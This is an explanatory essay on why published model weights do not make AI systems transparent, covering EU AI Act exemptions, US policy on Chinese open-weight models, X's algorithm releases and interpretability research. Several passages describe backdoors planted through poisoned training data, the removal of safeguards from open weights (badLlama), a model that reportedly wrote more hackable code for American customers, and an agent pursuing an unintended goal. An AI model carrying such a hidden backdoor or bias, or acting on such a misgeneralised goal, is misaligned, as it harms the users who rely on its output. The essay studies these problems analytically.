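The EU went further and gave open models a legal advantage because it considered them transparent. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to companies that build the models into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content.

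Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for some open models. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the parameters, "including the weights", and information on the model's architecture and usage. On similar terms, Article 54 excuses developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Neither exemption applies to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose developers have further duties under Article 55.

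| Duty under the AI Act | Closed model | Qualifying open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
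| Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Recital 102 says that open-source models contribute to research and innovation, and should count as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness" if their parameters and the information on their architecture and usage are public. Recital 104 explains that two duties still apply because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" or how the developer respected copyright. It also says that being transparent and open-source is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk.

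The Act therefore treats transparency as disclosing a model's parts, and the legislators understood that publishing one part doesn't disclose the others. They did not claim that anyone can understand the weights by reading them. Someone who has the weights, the architecture and the instructions can run and adapt a model, so the exemption is reasonable for the second duty, which exists to help companies build products.

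The exemption makes less sense for the documentation meant for regulators. Annex XI of the Act lists what this must contain, including how the developer trained and tested the model, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A regulator who downloads an exempt model can test it but cannot read any of this from the weights. The documentation would not settle which tendencies the model has, because training can produce some that nobody intended, but it would at least give a regulator something to compare the model's behaviour with.

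The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrow the exemption. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with very many users to get separate permission, as the licences for Meta's Llama models have. A developer who charges for access to the model does not qualify either. These conditions concern users' freedom and the developer's business, and a model that fails them may be as easy to inspect as one that passes.

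The rule on systemic risk probably excludes the largest open models from the exemption as well. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so a model like it would reach the threshold after roughly 16 trillion tokens. Several developers had trained on more than that by 2025. The exemption therefore applies mostly to models that the legislators considered less dangerous. Developers of the most capable models must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 to 55, even if they publish the weights.

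In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act as part of a package known as the digital omnibus, mainly to delay and simplify the rules for high-risk uses of AI. It did not propose changing the exemption in Article 53. Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model in certain circumstances, even if its developer has published nothing. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

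### Washington and the Chinese models

The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October 2026, despite the reported plans that prompted the companies' open letter in July. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a more piecemeal response that included bans on government purchases, technical defences against copying, and support for American competitors. Congress was considering a bill along the same lines, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

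Most of the officials' complaints did not depend on anything hidden in the weights. One was about how developers made their models. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and others of training their models on huge quantities of output taken from American ones. The advisory treats this practice, known as distillation, as theft of American companies' capabilities.

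Two committees of the House of Representatives raised broader concerns about Chinese AI models in a joint report on 20 November. Over seven months they had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China feared that American businesses would come to depend on the models. They compared the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a 5-billion-dollar programme to remove. The committees also feared misuse, since anyone with the weights of a model that is good at hacking can strip out its safeguards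 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The committees worried about what the models might do unprompted. A company that adopts a model, their chairmen wrote, also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". The fifth finding is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". All these models have published weights. If publication were enough to show how a model works, American engineers could see how the Chinese models differed by inspecting them, and the gaps in ordinary evaluations would matter much less. The committees were therefore assuming that the models are opaque, whereas Andreessen Horowitz told the Lords that the industry had already overcome this problem.

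Their finding is compatible with the weak form of the argument. "Ordinary evaluations" might miss things that specialists with the weights could find, and publication would then help American investigators. Some of the concealment that troubled the committees is simpler and concerns a product's origin. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without telling the buyer where it came from. A labelling rule could deal with much of this. One group of the committees' recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

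A month earlier, Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, had reported an experiment that exposed such a difference. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When it wrote an application for a US defence contractor, the code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable. People with black-box access could have run the same comparison if they had thought to change the customer's nationality. The comparison reveals a tendency but not its cause. Alibaba might have introduced it deliberately, or the model might have learned it from its training data. Anyone can download the weights, and whatever produces the difference is somewhere in them.

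The bill in Congress and the House committees' call to "Build the American Alternative" both aim to move users from Chinese open-weight models to American ones. This could reduce dependence on China whether or not anyone can interpret the weights. But the weights of an American model are no easier to interpret, so as a protection against hidden behaviour, switching mainly changes which developer users have to trust. Officials who believed that published weights made a model transparent would have less reason to care who had trained it.

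## Why does the case for open-source software not carry over to models?

Casado, Zuckerberg, OpenUK and the companies behind the July 2026 letter all cited the record of open-source software to support their claims about AI. In their letter, which NVIDIA reproduces, the companies point out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems the US military uses. That impressive record depends on properties of source code that model weights lack.

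### "Many eyes"

In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summed up the principle behind open-source software as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The argument is a good one, because programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run. They give things meaningful names, split the work into small functions and leave comments, because someone will have to change the program later. A reviewer who knows what the program is meant to do can check whether the code does it. If enough people look, one of them will probably have the knowledge that makes a particular flaw obvious. That person can point to the line and propose a correction, which others can read before anyone installs it. Users then get the corrected version in an ordinary update.

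Heartbleed, a flaw made public in April 2014, shows how open source code helps people fix problems even when reviewers are slow to find them. It was in OpenSSL, an open-source library that much of the web used for encryption. To check that a connection was alive, one computer could send another a short piece of text, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive other data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. Reviewers missed the flaw for two years, but once somebody noticed it, any competent programmer could see what was wrong. The maintainers fixed it by adding a check on the length, and released the fix the day they announced the flaw.

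In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), Zingg, Tramèr and two other computer scientists at ETH Zurich examine how much of the argument for open-source software carries over to language models. They assume a fully open model, the case most favourable to openness, and consider what users could do with it, whether or not they are likely to do it. They conclude that openness does much less for models than for software, mainly because people can't read a model as they read a program, can't easily repair it, and can't confirm that the published data and pipeline produced the published weights.

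### What the code contains

The program that runs a language model is itself quite readable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one in 2023, llama2.c, that does the whole job in about 700 lines. It runs transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Leaving out some rescaling and a step that marks each token's position, such a program works like this:

1. Open the weights file and load it into memory as a set of large tables of numbers. Each table has a label that gives its place in the calculation, such as "layer 7, query".
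2. Split the user's text into tokens and replace each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
3. Look up each token's row in the first table. The row is a list of numbers, often several thousand, and the program works on these lists from now on.
4. Multiply each token's list by three of the layer's tables to get three new lists, the query, the key and the value. Compare each token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. Convert the totals into shares that sum to 1, and use these shares to average the values. Multiply the average by a fourth table and add the result to the token's list.
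5. Multiply the token's list by another table, apply a fixed rule to each number, multiply by a further table, and add the result to the list again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer, using that layer's own tables.
7. Multiply the last token's list by a final table, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Convert the scores into probabilities.
8. Pick a token, print it, add it to the text and start again from step 3.

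None of these lines of code deals with medicine or computer viruses, or decides whether to refuse a request. A reviewer could find bugs in them, such as a mistake that lets a token use information from later tokens. But checking every line would show only that the program multiplies the right tables in the right order, regardless of the numbers in them.

Karpathy's program can run both a 15-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The same code can also run models that differ in more worrying ways. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) mentions "badLlama", a version of Meta's model without its safeguards. The two versions have the same architecture, so one program can run both. It will print a refusal with Meta's weights and dangerous instructions with badLlama's.

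### Reading and testing

Reviewers who want to know how a model behaves therefore have to examine its weights, but Zingg and colleagues write that there is "no clear semantic link" between the weights and the model's behaviour. Software engineers limit the complexity of their programs so that people can maintain them, while training sets no such limit on a model. A specialist can build a detector for a particular fault, but this takes more expertise than reading code and works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

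Adding reviewers does not make up for this. Suppose each of n reviewers has an independent chance p of noticing a flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, 500 independent reviewers will find it more than 99 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a million, they will find it about once in 2,000 tries. Real reviewers are not independent, since they tend to overlook the same things, but the calculation shows how much open review depends on code being readable enough to give each reviewer a small but real chance of seeing the problem.

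Many people can still run the model and test what it does, and Nobel and colleagues accept that openness helps here. But a tester who finds a fault has only an input and a bad output, whereas the person who found Heartbleed had a line of code. Nobel and colleagues give the example of chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data. Any user can notice this, but outsiders can only guess at the cause.

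Nobel and colleagues expect the training data to help a good deal with this, and it might settle the question about "delve", because a researcher could count how often the word appears. Zingg and colleagues are more doubtful that the data would help with dangerous faults. A leading model's training data is too large for anyone to inspect in enough depth, even with automated tools, and a few poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor. They concede that obscurity hinders attackers too, since someone who tampers with a model can't be sure what the tampering will do.

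### Fixing what the testers find

The maintainers of OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed by changing a few lines of code, but a developer who learns that a model gives out dangerous instructions has no such lines to change. The cheaper options are to train the model further on examples of good behaviour, or to use "unlearning" methods that try to remove particular knowledge. According to Zingg and colleagues, both are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault. They say that a developer can be certain of removing a vulnerability only by retraining the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do for every fault. Even retraining seems unlikely to give that certainty, because they also argue that a model can produce unsafe outputs when its data and training were sound.

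Checking a proposed repair is hard as well. On an open-source project, an outsider submits a "pull request", a set of suggested changes that the maintainers read before accepting. Nobel and colleagues argue that this can't work for open weights, because people can't confidently offer an improvement when they can't predict its effect. Further training may alter billions of numbers slightly, and no maintainer could judge the change by reading them. Maintainers could test the new model instead, but the tests may miss other changes. Many people have built their own models by training published ones further, so Nobel and colleagues go too far in saying that open weights also rule out "forks", in which people take a project in a new direction. Without the training data, these people can't change the architecture or start again, but their versions are separate models that behave differently.

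The repaired model then has to reach the people who use the old one. A company that sells access to a closed model can replace it for every customer overnight. Open-weight models have no established update channel, people may run them offline, and an update may not work with a version that a user has already adapted. Some users also do not want the repair. People install software security updates because the flaws expose them to attack. But if the flaw is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, the person who wants that help will keep the old copy, and updating everyone else's will not protect the victims.

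The testing is still useful even when no one repairs the model itself. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers learned much of what they know about language models' weaknesses from open-weight models, and applied it to closed ones too. Users can also put their own filters around a downloaded model. But the industry letter also promised that the community would improve the models over time, and there is not yet a way to do that as dependably as a patch fixes software.

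### The X algorithm

Elon Musk has tried to make a powerful system transparent by publishing code. On 31 March 2023 Twitter, which he owned and later renamed X, released much of the code that chooses posts for users' feeds. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reproduces a post in which Musk promised that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

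In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that the code Twitter released didn't specify how to rank tweets. Models trained on users' past behaviour did the ranking, and Twitter could not publish the models or their training data without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't run the system or find out why it had shown someone a particular tweet. For most of the models that detect rule-breaking tweets, Twitter withheld even the training code, because it worried that people would game them.

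Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was a formula. For each tweet, the models predicted how likely the user was to like it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplied each probability by a number that set how much that response counted, then added the results. A reply that drew an answer from the original author counted as much as 75 retweets, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). But these multipliers weren't in the code either. Twitter adjusted them often, so it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

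People who read the code learned that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, although Narayanan warned that this didn't mean two to four times the audience. A researcher at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics used the code to refute a rumour that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine. Others were alarmed to find labels such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_republican". Anil Dash, the chief executive of the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the truth about them was probably boring. A programmer can investigate such a label by searching the published program for every place that uses it. Nobody can search this way for a preference that a network has learned, because the preference has no label. One experienced coder told Fortune that "the actual magic is in some machine learning models", which Twitter had left out.

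In January 2026 X published the code of a new system that relied even more on learned models. In the release notes, X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules, leaving a transformer to do most of the ranking. Its engineers adapted the transformer code from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released in March 2024. That download was about 318 gigabytes (Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*), and almost all of it was weights. Anyone who downloaded it in 2024 had the code that X would later adapt to rank posts, but could have learned nothing from it about the feed, because the ranking model has different weights, which X trained on what its users liked, shared and ignored.

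The new system predicts 15 possible actions, from liking a post to blocking its author, and combines them as before:

score = m₁ × P(like) + m₂ × P(reply) + … + m₁₅ × P(report)

This time X withheld the multipliers, m₁ to m₁₅, "for security reasons". Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, while the chances for post B are 4 and 3 per cent. If likes and replies both have a multiplier of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. If the multiplier for replies is 10, B ranks higher, with 0.34 to A's 0.20. The formula is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which post the user will see. Someone who had the multipliers would still need the model to supply the probabilities.

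Comparing the two releases shows that X now takes into account whether users will pause over a post. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter did not appear to predict this, because he thought that ranking by it would spread trashy content that people stare at but would never share. The 2026 list includes such a prediction, called "dwell", though in January readers of the code could not see how much it counted.

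John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and gave a false impression that it could be audited. He also thought that X's own engineers could no longer understand the system's decisions because these had been moved into neural networks. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, said that researchers had the code but not the model they needed to run it. According to Narayanan, the 2023 system already used predictions to score posts, so Lazzaroni overstated the contrast when he said that it had used their actual numbers of likes and shares.

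X released more over the following months:

| Release | Ranking code | Multipliers for likes, replies and so on | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes | Yes, separately | No |
| January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| May 2026 | Yes | No | A small version |
| August 2026 | Yes, greatly expanded | Yes | Not the live one |

The small model in the May release, which X (2026) calls "mini Phoenix", has two layers and comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders can use it to watch the whole process run, but they can't assume that the live model would rank the same posts in the same order. In August, X published the multipliers and added a page where users can check whether its systems have put labels on their account or posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, the company's vice-president of product, saying people would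 be "fairly shocked" by how much X was releasing. With that release, X addressed several of the researchers' complaints about the January one, but it still did not publish the live model's weights.

Perhaps the most important finding about the feed came from an experiment that didn't require its code. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) had some users switch from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others switch the opposite way. The experiment involved nearly 5,000 people, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). Those who turned the algorithm on moved towards more conservative political opinions, and the effect lasted after they went back to the chronological feed. Reading the code could not have shown this, because the effect depends on how people respond to what they see.

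X's releases are strong evidence against relying on open code but weaker evidence against relying on open weights, because X withheld the weights of its real ranking model. If X published them, researchers could test the model on invented users and posts and measure which ones it favoured. That would remove Lazzaroni's difficulty but not Thickstun's, because X's engineers can already run these tests and, if Thickstun is right, still don't understand the model's decisions.

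### Where the contrast is weaker

A model release contains some ordinary software, to which the many-eyes argument fully applies. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious code in some models on Hugging Face, in the scripts that load a model or its data. A user who runs such a script may run malicious code on their computer. A reviewer can read the script and warn others without knowing anything about the weights. Reviewers can also check published training code for tricks, such as presenting the data in an order chosen to distort the model.

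People may still be able to understand something they can't read directly. Companies usually sell programs in compiled form, as machine instructions without the original names or comments, and specialists can often work out what these do. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, arrived without its source code, but analysts studied the compiled program and found that it was built to sabotage industrial equipment of the kind Iran used to enrich uranium. Some interpretability researchers hope to do the same with neural networks. Their job is harder because each machine instruction has a documented meaning and a person designed the program, whereas nobody designed the procedures in a network's weights.

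The evidence that open-source software is more secure is also mixed. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. Many popular projects have few reviewers, and the Heartbleed vulnerability was in a library that a large part of the internet depended on.

Source code can be opaque even to someone who reads all of it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a paper on automated decisions by governments and companies, makes this argument, pointing out that no general method can determine from a program's text everything it will do. In 1990, for example, a student could have written a few lines to search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and to stop on finding some. Each line would have been easy to understand, but nobody knew whether the program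 would ever stop until Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994. Most software is much easier to predict, partly because programmers can choose to write it that way, a choice that developers of neural networks don't yet have.

Kroll and his co-authors also objected that publishing a program doesn't prove that an organisation used it to make a particular decision. They proposed that organisations use cryptography to commit to their rules in advance and later prove that each decision followed them, without revealing the rules to the public. X's users have the problem that Kroll described, because their feed comes from the company's servers and the code on GitHub is only a copy. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outside reviewers verify that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*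 (2026). The reviewers would need access to X's servers to do this, even if the company had published all its code.

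## Why do the weights not show what a model computes or aims at?

X's engineers may not understand their own ranking model, even though they have all its weights. The easiest way to see how is to start with a model whose weights anyone can read, and then make it more complicated.

### A model that anyone can read

Imagine a weather station with two thermometers, one in the shade and one on the roof. A tiny model estimates the air temperature, y, from their readings:

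y = a·x₁ + b·x₂

Here x₁ is the reading in the shade, x₂ is the reading on the roof, and training sets the weights a and b. On every day in the training data, the two thermometers agreed, and the right answer was the reading they shared. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the data perfectly. The model could use only the shade reading (a = 1, b = 0), only the roof reading (a = 0, b = 1), or a combination such as a = 3 and b = −2. These three versions first differ on a sunny day, when the shade thermometer reads 20 degrees and the roof thermometer reads 30. They give 20, 30 and 0 degrees, respectively.

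Training does not pick out the sensible version. Because x₁ always equals x₂, the loss has the same derivative with respect to a and b, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. If the program starts with a = 0.3 and b = −0.1, it will end with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. People who had the training data and the program, but not its random starting numbers, could work out only that the weights add up to 1, whereas the weights themselves would let them see that the model relies mostly on the shade and will predict 23 degrees on the sunny day.

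In this case, publishing the weights does show how the model works, and it shows something that the code and data do not. The weights can be understood because each one applies to a named input, and the model calculates its answer directly from those inputs. In a neural network, most weights connect neurons that nobody has named.

### Different numbers, same model

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same output for every input. Suppose a neuron between the input and the output turns negative totals into zero. If its incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, an input of 4 becomes 8 and adds 24 to the output. If the incoming weight is 6 and the outgoing weight is 1, the same input becomes 24 and still adds 24. The results also match for every other input, so the size of one weight means nothing without the others.

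Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the model's outputs, as long as each neuron keeps its own connections. For a layer of 512 neurons, which is small by current standards, the number of possible orders has more than 1,100 digits.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a more thorough way to scramble the numbers. Someone could multiply the lists of numbers that stand for a language model's tokens by a matrix M, which mixes the numbers within each list, and then multiply the weights that read the lists by the inverse matrix, M⁻¹, which undoes the mixing. Nearly all of these numbers would change, but the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the fortieth number in a token's list to mean anything. The trick does not work where a rule such as "turn negatives into zero" acts on each neuron separately. The researchers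 think single neurons are more likely to have a meaning there, though they may not.

None of this would stop a determined reader, just as the lack of names and comments didn't stop the analysts of Stuxnet. Interpretability researchers work around the scrambling by looking for particular combinations of numbers, called directions, instead of single numbers. In some models, for example, subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "woman" gives a direction that corresponds to gender, and adding it to the list for "king" gives roughly the list for "queen". The researchers had to know which words to compare before they could find this direction.

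### Three features in two neurons

Finding directions would be easier if a network had a separate neuron for every feature, which here means a property of the input that the network keeps track of. Often it has more features than neurons. Take two neurons and three features of a piece of text: it is in French, it is about law, it mentions dogs. The network can give each feature its own direction, spaced evenly like the blades of a three-bladed propeller:

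- French: (1, 0)
- law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dogs: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For a French text unrelated to law or dogs, the activations are 1 and 0. The check for French gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the check for law gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

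| Features present | First neuron | Second neuron | What the next layer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| French | 1 | 0 | French |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 | Law |
| Dogs | −0.5 | −0.87 | Dogs |
| French and law | 0.5 | 0.87 | French and law, at half strength |
| All three | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second responds to law and dogs in opposite directions, so neither stands for a single feature. A French legal text about dogs produces the same activations as a text with none of these features, so neither a person reading the activations nor the later layers of the network can distinguish the two texts.

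Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition, and they trained small networks to find out when it arises. Each network had to squeeze a list of features through a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct the list. For a network without the rule that removes negatives, they give a formula for the loss. If all the features are equally important, it is roughly

loss = Σ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

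where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and the second sum runs over every ordered pair of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference between them. Giving two features a neuron each and dropping the third costs 1. The propeller leaves nothing out, but each of its six ordered pairs adds (−0.5)² = 0.25, for a total of 1.5, so dropping a feature is better. The rule that removes negatives reverses this. If only one feature is present at a time, all the interference in the propeller is negative, the rule removes it and the cost falls to zero.

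Superposition is therefore useful when features seldom occur together. In one experiment, the network had two neurons and five features of varying importance. When the features were nearly always present, it represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same kind of intermediate stage when all the features are equally important, with some directions overlapping while other features are still left out. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that barely interfere grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

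These are artificial networks with invented features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". But researchers have found the kind of mixing one would expect from superposition in language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that his colleagues at Anthropic found some neurons with an obvious meaning, while the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Researchers have since built tools that separate some of these mixtures, including the sparse autoencoders in the Anthropic work that Casper reviewed.

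### How a network adds

Even if researchers knew what all the activations meant, they would still have to work out what the network does with them. The best-studied case is modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. The network saw 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums during training and learned to do nearly all the others.

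Nobody had told it how to add. By studying the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out this procedure:

1. Place each number on a circle, by turning a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. Combine the two positions with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
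4. Do this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

A single circle would leave little margin between right and wrong answers. For example, 100 + 30 wraps around at 113 to give 17. On the circle with k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five circles count equally, their scores add up to 5 for 17 and only about 1.4 for 25.

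The researchers then tested their explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the values of k) made its performance much worse, while removing everything except these five slightly improved it. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the network made no more mistakes.

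This is the sort of understanding we should expect if the strong form of the argument is right, and Nanda and colleagues could not have got it from the network's answers alone. The network's results on unseen sums stayed poor for about 9,000 rounds of training and then improved quickly, which made the learning look sudden. Their method showed that the circular procedure had been growing steadily inside the network since about round 1,400.

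However, the researchers needed "significant amounts of manual effort" even though the network had only about 226,000 weights and they already knew exactly what task it did. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than ten million times as many weights, and nobody can list all the tasks it does.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can learn the same task in different ways, so studying one doesn't necessarily show researchers how the rest work. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found such differences even for addition on a clock with 59 hours. The researchers made small changes to the network's design that altered how much it relied on attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. Networks that relied on it heavily seemed to use the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used a different procedure, the Pizza.

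On an ordinary clock face, the Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers being added. For 1 and 5, that point is in the direction of 3. For 2 and 4, it is in the same direction but nearer the rim. For 7 and 11, it is in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and every pair with that sum has its halfway point on this line. The network therefore only has to work out which line the point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

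The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, even though the sums differ. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but the network's answers were less certain for numbers that were nearly opposite. It made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network got 33 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91 per cent with three.

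A finished network of either kind gives the right answer every time, so nobody could tell them apart by checking their answers. Many networks were of neither kind. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in neat circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12 per cent. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

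Two papers from a group based mainly at McGill University dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one general plan. It resembles an old method of finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer in its own way, and only the right answer fits them all. The paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that do the same search but store their data differently.

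Both sides could be right so far, one about the plan and the other about the details, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the Clock itself in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, and found that the first layer of the supposed Clock arranged pairs of numbers in the same disc as the Pizza. After studying hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

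They could check the earlier work because its authors had published their weights, which illustrates the weak form of the argument. But the case does little to support the strong form, because two and a half years after the first paper, specialists who had every weight of a network that adds whole numbers below 59 still disagreed about how it does so.

### Moving the coin

The weather model had two rules that agreed throughout training and disagreed on a sunny day. The same can happen with goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and training strengthened whatever behaviour led to it. In every training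 level the coin was at the far right, beside a wall.

The agent (the trained player) became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in other places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles well, but it used that skill to go somewhere its trainers had not intended. The training code rewarded only the coin and contained no mistake. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, just as any two weights adding up to 1 had fitted the temperatures.

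Langosco and colleagues had the agent's weights and examined its internals. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The researchers calculated which parts of the picture most affected the critic's estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. They also compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there.

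To test whether the agent was trying to reach the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, although the reward had been for the coin. The internal evidence about the critic was correct, but using it to predict where the agent would go would have given the wrong answer.

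Once people know about an ambiguity like this, they can often remove it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any further information about rewards. But a developer has to suspect that two goals have coincided in training before taking any of these steps, and a language model's training data could contain a great many such pairs.

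### Where a goal is stored

Programmers can often find an ordinary program's goal written in its code. Suppose two programs each walk along a corridor of five squares to the exit at square 5. The first contains the line "target = 5" and a rule for moving towards the target. Anyone can read the goal in that line and change it by editing one number. The second contains only a list of moves: at square 1 go right, at square 2 go right, and so on. It also reaches the exit, but none of its entries refers to the exit, and its goal is a description of what all the entries do together.

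A trained network need not work like the first program. Training adjusts the weights according to whether the agent's moves earned reward, and a large collection of habits can earn as much as a stored target. The CoinRun agent might have nothing that represents "the right-hand end", only many tendencies to run right when the way is clear and to jump when it is not. The reward is not stored in the agent either. The training program gave 10 points for the coin, and the finished agent runs without that program.

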